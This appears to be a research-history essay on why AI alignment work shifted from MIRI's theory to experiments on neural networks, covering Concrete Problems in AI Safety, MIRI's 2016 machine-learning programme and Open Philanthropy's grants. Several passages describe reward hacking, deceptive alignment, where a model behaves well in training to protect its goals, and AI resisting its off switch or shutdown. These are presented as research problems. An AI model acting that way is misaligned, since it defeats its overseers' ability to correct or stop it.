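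He gave the example of an AI that learns to make people smile. At first it can only do this by making them happy, so it passes every test. Later it becomes powerful enough to cover the world with pictures of smiling faces. Steinhardt called this "an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI", and Amodei said it had a very brittle model of the world. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between happiness and a smiley face perfectly well, and that its programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood what they had trained it to want. He argued that an AI with false beliefs runs into trouble and can correct them, but that nothing in the world corrects an AI with the wrong values.

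Amodei and Steinhardt found this class of failures implausible in 2013. Three years later they included a version of it, called "reward hacking", in their list of problems for machine-learning researchers to study. Their example of a cleaning robot that hides messes under materials it can't see through is much easier to take seriously than the example of a universe full of smiley faces.

Yudkowsky and Steinhardt also disagreed about method. Yudkowsky asked for an AI that pursues a goal but won't stop people from pressing its off switch. Steinhardt suggested a program that regularly checks for a stop signal and halts when it gets one. Yudkowsky said this check would only be a property of the machine, and a clever agent would build itself a new machine without the switch. Steinhardt replied that using the term "rational agent" already meant assuming too much about what AI would look like, and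 that classical decision theory was a bad framework for AI. Shah made that complaint in more detail five years later.

### Who could do the work

Yudkowsky believed he had to get a problem 50% or 80% solved before he could hand it to outsiders. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a clear description in English was enough, since academics know how to turn that into a formal problem.

Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle, the difficulty an AI has in trusting a successor that reasons as it does, was not a big obstacle to AI and might prove irrelevant. MIRI worked on it because it was "crisp" enough for other people to start on. Steinhardt had heard Yudkowsky say this several times, but had assumed he meant it was a small obstacle on the way to safe AI. Other readers may have made the same mistake and concluded that MIRI thought nobody could build safe AI without this mathematics.

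If MIRI chose problems partly because mathematicians could pick them up, that supports the personnel explanation. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people in Steinhardt's field and less with whichever academics would listen. Muehlhauser said he already spent much of his time trying to interest academics. He thought the bigger disagreement was about secrecy, because knowing how to build a safe AI might also help somebody build an unsafe one. A group that worries about this will probably publish less and recruit more slowly, although Muehlhauser didn't say secrecy had held MIRI back.

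Steinhardt thought people would have plenty of reason to work out how an AI could learn what to value, even before AI became superhuman. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky expected that to still be true in 30 years. Less than four years later, Amodei and Christiano published their paper on learning from human preferences. 80,000 Hours' *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017) lists their co-authors, including Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind. Their method addressed a modest version of the problem, and Yudkowsky could fairly say that the hard part remained.

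But the critics weren't asking MIRI to run experiments either. Steinhardt proposed a concrete research question he had heard from Christiano, but it was also theoretical: how could an AI with unlimited computing power learn a utility function it didn't know? In 2013 even the people closest to machine learning seem to have had no obvious experiment to suggest.

In January 2014 Steinhardt spoke to Muehlhauser again, and MIRI (2014) published a summary. This time Steinhardt named an obstacle, saying that MIRI had trouble reaching other researchers more because of differences in culture and communication than because of the length of its arguments. He would have started from ordinary engineering, by pointing out that badly designed systems cause harm and that people rely on autonomous systems more every year, so somebody must find out how to avoid unacceptable errors. Muehlhauser had already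 drafted a piece along those lines, but said that some people weren't excited about the framing.

### Problems "ready for experimentation today"

Amodei and Steinhardt tried the engineering approach themselves in 2016, when they wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano, Olah and two others (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper, which appeared a few months before Christiano's essay on prosaic AI, described five ways in which a machine-learning system might cause accidents, such as damaging things its designers forgot to mention or failing in conditions unlike its training.

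"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" aimed to change what people studied and how they studied it. It said that people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that invoking it could lead to imprecise speculation. It described MIRI's work as more philosophical and not much focused on modern machine learning. It called for "concrete safety problems that are ready for experimentation today" and proposed experiments for other researchers to run.

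One of these was about speech recognition. A system trained on clear recordings does badly with background noise or an unfamiliar accent, and often assigns high confidence to its mistakes. Amodei and colleagues challenged researchers to train a system whose confidence matches its accuracy, even in conditions missing from its training data. Of a hundred transcriptions given 70% confidence, about 70 should be right. A graduate student could start on this problem the same week and would be able to tell whether the solution worked.

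That August, Amodei explained the motive in an interview with the risk researcher Seth Baum, which Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. He had looked for earlier research and found it scattered across unconnected papers, much of it from before the recent advances in neural networks. He found the writings of Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking but too far from the systems he worked with. He called his difference with the AI safety community "tactical". He wanted to guess what might go wrong, test the guess, find it partly right and try again, because he thought science had made a lot of progress that way.

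Amodei also thought machine-learning researchers had stayed away partly because it was unclear how anyone would work on the problem. He attributed to this many of the doubts of people like Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of worries about long-term AI risk. Etzioni praised the new paper. Conn described another barrier after watching a series of White House symposia on AI that summer. Speakers kept insisting that long-term concerns were not up for discussion, then raised control, transparency and bias, which matter for advanced AI too. This suggests that the topic's reputation put people off more than its content did.

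Vagueness and a poor reputation could explain why so few machine-learning researchers joined the field, but not why the people already in it preferred theory. Amodei also had a new paper to promote, so he may have been too optimistic about its reception. He told Baum that he had never met anyone who thought nobody should work on these problems. He said the share of researchers working on them had been too low a year earlier, but that a number of people had offered to help since he joined OpenAI. That fits the institutional explanation, since they came forward once there was a respectable agenda and a well-funded employer.

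By July 2017 Amodei had gone further. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) summarizes his view that the research most valuable for safety also helps with today's problems and can be done like any other machine-learning research. This approach made recruiting much easier, but it also made safety research harder to tell apart from ordinary product development, which is the basis of Ngo's later complaint that AI companies captured the shift to practical work.

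### Engineering and philosophy

In January 2022 Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, returned to the divide he had argued about with Yudkowsky. His series *More Is Different for AI* contrasts an Engineering approach to AI risk with a Philosophy approach. Engineers start from the failures of existing systems and ask which will get worse. Philosophers think about the limit of very advanced systems, and accept thought experiments that would be absurd if applied to any current system. Both worry about AI with the wrong objectives, but engineers point to Facebook's recommendation system, while philosophers give a conceptual argument.

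They also disagree about which problems will last. An engineer sees a self-driving car that fails in snow as a serious safety problem, while a philosopher may expect more data to fix it and worry more about tasks for which people can't supply correct answers even in principle.

Steinhardt came from the Engineering side but had more sympathy for Philosophy than the typical machine-learning researcher, whose sympathy he put at roughly 0%. He had come to think that Engineering, taken seriously, leads to some of Philosophy's conclusions. In *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, Steinhardt (2022) borrowed the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 idea that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. Machine learning has already gone through such changes. GPT-3, for instance, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Given this record, engineers should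 expect future systems to fail in ways that no present system does, and they will need something other than present systems to anticipate those failures.

In *ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes*, Steinhardt discusses deceptive alignment, a thought experiment in which a model works out that it is in training and behaves well so that its trainers won't change its goals. He says he usually begins by doubting such stories, but some of the doubt goes away when he remembers how often larger models have gained unexpected abilities.

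Steinhardt's complaint about Philosophy is that it underrates data. In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes, often invisible to a person, that make a neural network give a wrong answer. They found them in small image classifiers, but the finding held up through several large changes in how people built and trained networks. Nine years later, Steinhardt knew of no neural network that was immune, and the best partial remedy had not changed.

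He also cited the biologists who chose to study viruses that infect bacteria, even though colleagues doubted that anything so simple could reveal much. Their work helped found molecular biology. One reader objected that those biologists already knew a great deal about humans and so knew what to look for. An alien who had seen only bacteria might conclude that intelligent beings reproduce by splitting in two. AI researchers are arguably closer to the alien's position, since nobody has examined a superintelligence.

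Asked about the balance, Steinhardt guessed that people in machine learning would by default rely 95% on evidence and 5% on philosophy. He recommended something closer to half and half, and put himself at 70–30.

He describes committed engineers who thought the philosophers were confused, and committed philosophers who thought most engineering work had nothing to do with long-term safety, though he does not say that this split delayed work on neural networks. If his description is accurate, someone who trained neural networks to test a philosopher's worry could expect little respect from either group. It also means that MIRI was not alone in being doctrinaire, since a machine-learning researcher with no sympathy for thought experiments was rejecting half of the subject in advance.

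### Was there anything to experiment on?

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), by Amanda Askell and others, gave a simpler explanation. In a passage that Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*, the paper says that anyone who can address a problem directly needs a good excuse for not doing so. It says alignment researchers used to have one, because "general purpose, highly capable AIs were not available for investigation", but that large language models had removed it.

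Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote the paper, and they had also led *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which said in 2016 that several safety problems were ready for experiments. The two claims are compatible only if the excuse is narrow. Askell and colleagues say that most earlier alignment research dealt with very specialized systems, tested one technique on part of the problem, or was speculative and theoretical. They were trying to train a general assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and no general assistant existed in 2016.

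Amodei and colleagues had similarly suggested in 2016 that some of their five problems might have received so little attention because they seldom arise in simple settings or with simple agents. A robot in an empty room has no vase to knock over, for example, and an agent may have to be quite sophisticated before it can cheat in a dangerous way. They expected the problems to matter more as AI systems became more complex.

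Researchers could have studied several problems with the models of 2016 to 2019. Image classifiers and speech recognizers were good enough for work on adversarial examples and overconfidence. Game-playing programs and simulated robots were good enough for the 2017 experiments on human feedback. In 2019 Leike, Ngo and a colleague at DeepMind worked on training characters in a virtual world to follow instructions in ordinary language. By then OpenAI's language models were good enough for a first project using human feedback.

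Researchers did not yet have models that could follow instructions on almost any subject, find the flaw in an argument, or help a person check another model's work. The more ambitious ideas for scalable oversight depended on such abilities, and Christiano found that these ideas needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected. Researchers would also have had difficulty looking for deliberate deception in a program that played Atari games.

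Anthropic's explanation accounts for the delay in direct research on general assistants, which was hardly possible before GPT-2 and not very rewarding before GPT-3. It doesn't explain why so few people ran the experiments that were possible. A researcher who accepted the 2016 list could have started on most of it with equipment that many universities had.

Alignment researchers were also helping to build the models, although the explanation treats the supply of models as external to the field. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough to have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences" with people. This was part of his case for moving from GPT-1 to much larger models. Geoffrey Irving told the writer Sebastian Mallaby that the team at OpenAI had struggled to get models to follow instructions and then decided to "just make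 the language models stronger". *What just happened?*, which includes both quotations, also reports Ngo's understanding that Irving supported this strategy inside OpenAI and Christiano opposed it.

Irving's recollection supports Anthropic's claim that weak models were a real obstacle. But both had reasons to favor that explanation. Irving was describing a decision that he had backed and that others now blame for speeding up AI, and Anthropic was a new company that planned to train its own large models.

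Some evidence comes from people with less at stake. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) appeared in the same year as Anthropic's paper. It gave a new list of research problems, partly in response to safety challenges introduced by recent large models. Most of these researchers worked at universities or at Google, although John Schulman was at OpenAI. He and Steinhardt had also helped write the 2016 list. They evidently thought that large models had changed what was worth studying, but they hadn't needed those models to write the first list.

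### DeepMind before it turned to language models

DeepMind faced few of the usual obstacles to practical alignment work. It had money, computers and some of the best deep-learning researchers, and its co-founder Legg had given talks about the risks of advanced AI before he started the company. If this work was still hard to get started there, MIRI's beliefs can't be the main reason.

Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018. In *What just happened?* he recalls two teams that Legg had recently founded. One worked on AGI safety. The other was a secretive group trying to build AGI, which some employees nicknamed the "danger team". Both were unusual at DeepMind for taking AGI so seriously, which Ngo says made recruiting difficult. The safety team mostly hired people without a conventional background in machine learning. The other team consisted mainly of engineers, because few research scientists wanted to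 focus on AGI.

That is stronger evidence for the personnel explanation than MIRI's small staff of theorists, because a team at a leading AI company, with salaries to offer, apparently struggled to attract the specialists it wanted. The reason Ngo gives has more to do with prestige. Ambitious scientists in the company had other projects to choose from, and AGI still sounded eccentric. The personnel and institutional explanations are therefore hard to separate in this case.

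Ngo also remembers a 2019 talk in which Leike told the safety team that AGI might be about six years away. Leike's reasons were much like those for expecting existing methods to keep improving with more computing power. Ngo thinks almost nobody else at DeepMind was sympathetic, apart from Legg. But he is recalling his colleagues' opinions seven years later, after the success of scaling made the talk look prescient, and he could easily have missed people who agreed without saying so.

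If he is roughly right, though, this is good evidence for honest uncertainty. These people trained neural networks professionally or worked near people who did, had no commitment to agent foundations, and had seen AlphaGo win. Most of them still didn't expect current methods to produce AGI within a few years.

They also disagreed about which kind of deep learning mattered. According to Ngo, the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed that an AI would need a body, at least a virtual one. The AGI team spent a while developing a huge game world called Gaia, where simulated creatures would hunt and eat one another, repeating part of human evolution. Ngo doesn't think it led to anything. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, thought language had limited value to a system that had never experienced the things the words referred to. OpenAI's first two GPT models therefore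 attracted little attention.

Irving changed this when he moved from OpenAI to DeepMind. According to a passage Ngo quotes from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Irving told his new colleagues that they were already in a race and were behind. He also brought the argument of "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI. The paper argues that a model can learn much about the world from text alone, because people have put a great deal of their experience into words. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis later admitted that he had expected the method to fail because it "seemed too easy".

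Irving had a stronger case than he could present to his colleagues, because he wasn't free to tell them that OpenAI had built models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. Amodei had also written a long document around 2018 arguing that progress came mainly from large amounts of computing power, but he never released it. Some of the best evidence for taking language models seriously was therefore inside one company. Researchers elsewhere may have been slow partly because they were honestly uncertain and the company hadn't shared this evidence with them.

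### What experts called a mistake

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published in 2024 by the nonprofit research group FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked, among other things, what big mistakes the field had made. The answers varied a great deal, but the most common themes included relying too much on theoretical argument, being too insular, putting people off with strange or extreme views, and supporting the companies that were racing to build AGI.

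The interviewer warned readers to take the results lightly. The sample was small and included nobody from MIRI, because the people invited from there were unavailable. The interviewer acknowledged this gap, which is serious because many of those interviewed criticized MIRI. The question was also about mistakes rather than causes, and someone could think that the field had argued too abstractly and still believe that practical work was slow because the models were too weak. Everyone also answered after ChatGPT's release, when it was much easier to see what theory had missed.

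The experts had similar complaints but disagreed about what the first human-level AI would look like. Seven expected it to be broadly similar to current language models, with improvements, while four leaned towards something quite different. Two of the seven said that researchers should concentrate on current methods regardless of how likely those methods were to lead to human-level AI, because researchers can learn more by examining a real system than by imagining a future one. Christiano had argued much the same in 2016, when researchers had far less to examine.

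Daniel Filan, the podcast host who had questioned Christiano about agent foundations, pointed out in his own interview that not long ago many people expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. He wondered whether they were now making the same mistake with language models. An alignment researcher who switched to deep learning right after AlphaGo's victory might well have spent the next three years on game-playing agents.

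## MIRI's machine-learning programme and the record of staff, papers and grants

In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and six months before Christiano's essay on prosaic AI, MIRI (2016) announced a machine-learning programme. Half of its research team would spend most of their time, for at least a year, on what to do if methods like those of the day led to human-level AI. But half of the team was only three people, Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, and by the end of 2017 they had moved on to other things.

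The people involved explained most of this within about two years, well before GPT-3, so hindsight influenced their explanations less than it did the interviews and memoirs of the 2020s.

Around March 2016, Taylor came to think that safety researchers should spend more time on machine learning, and some of her colleagues began to expect advanced AI sooner. She talked to Yudkowsky, Soares and Christiano, among others, and drew up a list of problems. MIRI credited Yudkowsky and Christiano with many of the initial ideas and thanked Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt for discussions, so the theorists and their critics were on good terms. That August, MIRI (2016) also listed Stuart Armstrong and Ryan Carey among the people working on the problems, and expected modest progress.

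### The eight problems

In a 2016 talk, which MIRI posted the following February as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor said the programme assumed that future AI would probably still rely heavily on something like deep learning, that it would probably arrive within a couple of decades, and that it would be a good idea to build AI that carries out limited tasks. "Cure cancer" counts as a task in this sense, but "learn what humans value and do what they would approve of" is too abstract. Taylor wasn't confident that all three assumptions were true, but she thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. Christiano argued something similar a few months later.

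Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described eight areas of research:

- **Inductive ambiguity identification:** getting a system to notice when its training examples don't settle the answer, and to ask a person.
- **Robust human imitation:** training a system to copy a person doing something difficult. In one common method, a second network tries to tell the copy from the original, so the imitator only has to get right what the second network can detect.
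- **Informed oversight:** helping a person judge what the system has done. Someone grading a story written by an AI would want to know if the AI had plagiarized it.
- **Generalizable environmental goals:** making a system aim at a real sandwich in the room, and not at getting hold of the button that people press to reward it for sandwiches.
- **Conservative concepts:** getting a system that has studied 100 burritos to make more normal burritos, and not tiny ones because they are cheaper.
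- **Impact measures:** getting a system to build a house for a homeless family without tearing down the neighbors' houses for materials.
- **Mild optimization:** getting a system to accept a 99.9% chance of success, when it could gain a little more by making sure nobody can switch it off.
- **Averting instrumental incentives:** designing a system that has no motive to gather resources or resist shutdown, even where this would help with its task.

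Several of these overlap with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared around the same time. But Amodei and his co-authors looked for problems that people could study with existing systems, while Taylor and colleagues preferred broader topics that hardly anyone had explored. Taylor's group also wanted much stronger guarantees than machine-learning researchers usually ask for, such as that the system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

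### Getting a classifier to ask

For example, Taylor and colleagues introduced their work on ambiguity with an old parable about a neural network that the US army built to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well. The researchers then found that all the photos of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all the photos of American tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had only learned to measure brightness.

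The rules "bright pictures show Soviet tanks" and "tanks of this shape are Soviet" both fit such training data perfectly. A picture of a Soviet tank under a cloudy sky would tell them apart, and a good system would detect that its training data had no such picture and ask how to classify one.

An existing method called KWIK learning, for "knows what it knows", treats this as a game. The learner has a set H of hypotheses and assumes that one of them, h*, is true. Each hypothesis assigns every input x a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a person would label the tank Soviet. When a new input xᵢ arrives, the learner can do one of two things:

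- give an answer ŷᵢ, and lose the whole game if |ŷᵢ − h*(xᵢ)| > ε, where ε is the largest error anyone will tolerate
- say "I don't know" and see what label a person gives

It has to avoid losing without saying "I don't know" too often, so it keeps every hypothesis that has fitted the labels so far. If they all agree to within ε about the new input, it can safely answer, because the true hypothesis is one of them; otherwise it asks.

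In the simplest case, where every label is a definite yes or no, each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, since two hypotheses that disagree can't both be right. A learner that starts with 1,000 hypotheses needs at most 999 questions, however many pictures it is given. If the labels are noisy, it needs more questions but can still succeed with high probability.

Taylor pointed out two weaknesses in the method. It works only for small or simple sets of hypotheses, and it assumes the set contains the truth, although no set that fits in a computer is likely to contain an exact description of the world.

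She tried to get by with a weaker assumption. Suppose the system has beliefs Q about which labelling rule f is correct, while the beliefs it ought to have are P, which nobody knows. Taylor assumed only that Q isn't too far off:

Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every f

If k is 10, a rule that deserves a probability of 50% must get at least 5%. If the system finds a way of acting that has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster according to Q, the chance according to P is at most ten times higher, or one in 100,000, because P never gives a rule more than ten times the probability that Q does. So a system with somewhat wrong beliefs can still be safe if it is cautious enough. Taylor reported promising early results for some kinds of learning. About a year later she thought this line of work was probably a dead end, though she wasn't very confident of that.

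All of this work is mathematics, and none of it required training a network. MIRI was now thinking about a different kind of AI, but it still worked the same way as before.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI later said he didn't think any of the institute's major programmes, including this one, had focused on prosaic alignment. As he understood it, the programme's premise was that AI might develop from current machine learning, but that aligning it would still take deep new insights into intelligence. The programme and Christiano's essay were about much the same kind of AI, but MIRI was less hopeful that anyone could align it without a better theory.

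### Why the programme stopped

MIRI used to score its own progress on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable") and compare the scores with its predictions. It put most of its machine-learning work under "error tolerance" and "value specification". According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, it had predicted a 3 in both for 2016 but scored a 1 and a 2. Its work on logical uncertainty and related problems, part of agent foundations, scored a 5. For 2017, Soares predicted a 1 in both machine-learning categories.

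Taylor's own explanation, in 2017, was mainly that the problems were very hard. She had included them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but she had no strong intuition about how to solve them. People at MIRI had felt sure that logical uncertainty had some kind of solution, and they eventually found one, but for environmental goals she couldn't even say what mathematical statement would count as a solution.

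She also wrote that she leaned strongly towards theory, and that the problems had turned out to be a bad fit for pure theory. She officially led the programme but had mostly done other things. In September 2016 she worked on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. She spent November and December thinking about why Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed, and February to April 2017 on strategy and on how groups form beliefs. She thought this had been a good use of her time, but admitted it made the official story somewhat misleading.

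MIRI said in *2017 in review* (2018) that it had reduced its focus on the programme because the problems had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research. It added that the researchers working on the programme had moved on to other projects, on good terms. Their departure was the main reason MIRI spent less than planned that year, so they had presumably left the payroll and not just changed topics. By Taylor's account, the programme had barely started before they left. Their departure is therefore only part of the explanation for its end, though outsiders sometimes give it as the reason.

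MIRI could have afforded to hire replacements, so the institutional explanation doesn't work here, at least as far as money goes. In 2017 it raised about $5.8 million, more than two and a half times as much as in 2016, and spent just under $2.1 million. About 42% of the donations came in cryptocurrency during that year's boom, but even without those, MIRI raised well over a million dollars more than it spent.

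Staffing explains the record much better. A team of theorists took on problems that didn't suit theory and drifted back to problems that did. Somebody who liked experiments might have got further, since Amodei and his co-authors were proposing experiments on some of the same problems. For instance, they treated the tank problem as a question of how systems behave on data unlike their training data, which researchers could begin to test by training a network on one set of pictures and running it on a different set. The strongest doctrinal explanation, that MIRI's leaders thought machine learning irrelevant, looks less likely, because they would hardly have put half their researchers on it.

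### Engineering, but not deep learning

MIRI reported in an April 2017 update that its senior staff had come to expect human-level AI somewhat sooner. They were struck that AlphaGo had involved no great conceptual advance, and that existing methods had met "surprisingly few obstacles" on their way to beating the best human players. They still saw a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built human-level AI by 2035. But they now put more weight on AI that resembled the machine learning of the day, and they were looking for software engineers to build and test ideas rather than simply going back to pure theory.

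Soon after AlphaGo, MIRI drew nearly the conclusion that its critics say it missed. But its response was unusual. From 2017 it put much of its effort into new research that needed far more programming. One aim was to replace deep learning rather than align it. MIRI looked for entirely new foundations for optimization, as an alternative to gradient descent, that would be designed from the start to be transparent and easy to align.

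This is better evidence than the 2014 agenda that doctrine shaped MIRI's choice of research, because MIRI now had money, was hiring engineers, and took deep learning seriously as a route to powerful AI, yet still thought its best chance lay in building something else. MIRI seems to have kept believing, through every change in its circumstances, that nobody could align neural networks as they were.

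Hiring for this work was slow, though easier than for agent foundations, which had required people whose taste in research matched MIRI's extremely closely. In 2017 MIRI had candidates spend a summer training as research engineers and hired one of them. It also decided to keep most of the new results secret by default. *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) defends this policy. One of MIRI's worries was that publishing might bring powerful AI closer and leave less time for alignment.

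According to *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy*, Soares reported by the end of 2020 that the new directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to continue. MIRI later made policy and public communication its main work.

### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy carried out what was probably the most thorough outside review of MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five recent papers and results that it thought especially good, all from agent foundations. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, and two of them reviewed each of the first four papers. Seven professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research might make AI safer. Staff and advisers then discussed it all for a day.

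They found most of the work technically difficult but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems was crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

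Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 instead.

The advisers weren't neutral. As MIRI (2016) noted when it announced the grant, all four had just written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* together. That paper argued for a different kind of research. But the outside reviewers were mostly unimpressed too, apart from one who admired a paper on computer-checked proofs. Christiano, who had the most developed rival plan, tended to be the most optimistic of the four about MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he had worked on these questions longest and better understood how MIRI's research could help.

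The sample may have been a little unfair. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, partly to see whether further hires would be useful and partly to avoid older papers that Christiano might have worked on. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made real progress, reviewers wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for. The prediction came true, but because it would have done so in either case, it isn't evidence about the quality of the research.

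The review barely covered the machine-learning programme, because MIRI had done very little work on it yet. Open Philanthropy cited the programme as one reason to hope that MIRI's research would improve, but doubted that MIRI would have much advantage in a field where so many others were working. So by 2016 the largest funder was, if anything, mildly encouraging MIRI to move towards machine learning.

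Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of talking had often made mainstream AI researchers dismissive of the alignment problem, or reluctant to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. If so, apart from its choice of research, MIRI slowed the turn to practical work by putting off the people who could have trained neural networks. This is only Open Philanthropy's impression, although Conn's description of the White House symposia that summer gives it some support.

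### Dewey's note and the later grants

In 2017 Dewey published his own thoughts on MIRI's theoretical work, which MIRI calls highly reliable agent design. He doubted it would be useful and thought an approach like Christiano's, in which AI systems learn from people how to reason, was more promising. He also argued that MIRI's theory "has not gained much support among AI researchers", which made it a poor way to attract more of them to the field. He concluded that MIRI was about the right size.

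The point about support is sensible if the aim is to recruit machine-learning researchers, but it is weaker evidence about the research itself, because most of those researchers had never thought seriously about the problem MIRI was trying to solve. Soares wrote a reply.

That October Open Philanthropy increased its support anyway. It explained in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* that an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had written a very positive review of logical induction. Its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had some real chance of being extremely valuable. It aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. MIRI had won the money with its most theoretical work, and its machine-learning programme had no comparable result to show.

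Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another grant in 2019. The amounts look small beside some of its other grants:

| Year | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 |
| 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | about $5 million |
| 2017 | MIRI | $3.75 million over three years |
| 2017 | Other university-affiliated groups and researchers | almost $10 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
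| 2019 | MIRI | $2.65 million over two years |

MIRI received a little under 9% of the 2017 money in the table, or about 27% if OpenAI is left out. The OpenAI grant is hard to classify because it bought Karnofsky a seat on the board of a company that was trying to build advanced AI, and only some of OpenAI's staff worked on safety.

Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder and the best-known advocates of practical alignment work were therefore part of the same social circle, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, though this doesn't show that the grant was a mistake.

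The timing supports a modest version of the institutional explanation. Open Philanthropy made its first grant in AI safety in 2015, and within two years Christiano and Amodei were running experiments on human feedback at OpenAI. But OpenAI's original money came from elsewhere, and both researchers already favored this kind of work, so Open Philanthropy's funding may have helped the turn along but can't have started it.

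### How small was the minority?

People often describe those who wanted to work on current methods as a minority in the early field, but how true this is depends on what one counts.

Even at the height of its interest in machine learning, MIRI had few staff working on it. Three researchers were supposed to spend most of their time on it, and their leader says that she mostly didn't. MIRI also published much more theory than machine-learning work. *2018 AI safety literature review and charity*, a guide for donors, found that most of what MIRI had published since its 2016 move towards machine learning was still agent foundations. The reviewer, who had thought the move was a mistake, concluded that not much had changed.

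From 2017, though, MIRI kept much of its engineering work secret, so classifying papers and forum posts from those years makes it look more theoretical than it was. This method also gives extra weight to academics, who need papers for their careers, and to people who like to argue publicly on forums.

Measured by funding, the advocates of practical work were no longer a minority after 2017. OpenAI's grant alone was eight times the size of MIRI's and more than five times everything MIRI raised that year. These figures don't show how many people worked in the field, and MIRI was only part of it, but they suggest that the balance had shifted several years before GPT-3, at least among funders.

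Influence is harder to measure than staff, papers or grants. In September 2026, LessWrong users were arguing about Christiano's appointment to the OpenAI Foundation's board. One of them, who had worked on AI safety in the Bay Area since 2016, recalled that for much of that time the field had two main thought leaders, Yudkowsky, who was pessimistic, and Christiano, who was more hopeful.

Another user objected that Christiano had never done much to reassure the public, but then agreed that he was probably a counterweight to Yudkowsky within the safety community. So he may have been one of the two people everybody listened to, even if few people were working on his ideas in 2016. Records from the time partly support this. In 2017 MIRI ran three research workshops, one each on agent foundations, its machine-learning programme and Christiano's research agenda. Open Philanthropy relied on his judgement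 in deciding how much to give MIRI.

Christiano had the attention of both the main theoretical institute and the main funder, which makes it more puzzling that the work took years to grow. Perhaps many people found him persuasive but couldn't train a neural network, or perhaps the models of the time were too weak for his more ambitious ideas, as he found at OpenAI.

### MIRI's reasons for choosing theory

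When people asked why Open Philanthropy's advisers valued MIRI's research so little, MIRI named its pessimism about existing methods as one source of disagreement. It thought that people could align only a small fraction of the vast range of possible smarter-than-human systems, and that a random successful design would almost certainly not be one of them. On this view, the most useful thing a researcher could do was to influence how people designed the first such systems, to help ensure that they could be aligned.

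MIRI also argued that a formal theory of reasoning might lead to much stronger guarantees than most people thought possible. It wanted to start with the least understood problems, since these would probably take the longest and were most likely to change how people saw the rest. This last reason doesn't depend on pessimism about neural networks. Someone who expected Amodei and other machine-learning researchers to handle the practical problems could sensibly choose theory because nobody else would do it. Open Philanthropy accepted part of this argument, since one of its reasons for the 2016 grant was that MIRI was unlikely to get much money from traditional sources.

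But in 2014, when MIRI published its agenda, hardly anyone was working on the practical problems. The division of labor makes more sense as a reason for staying with theory after 2016 than for starting with it.

### Yudkowsky's complaint about funders

Yudkowsky has since argued that funders' mistaken beliefs did a lot of damage. He says Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists in Oxford expected human-level AI too late and thought disaster too unlikely, and that these beliefs determined where the money went. His main examples are a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, with a median date about 30 years away, and a report in which Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe at around 5%. Yudkowsky recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that MIRI should expect funding decisions to rest on roughly those views. He asked people who had been there to correct him if he was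 wrong.

Several people disputed the part about Oxford. One had run a 2017 exercise in which staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group there, drew curves of when they expected human-level AI. The eight median dates were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so five were at most 17 years away. Another commenter remembered that many people at the time, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy, expected human-level AI in ten to twenty years.

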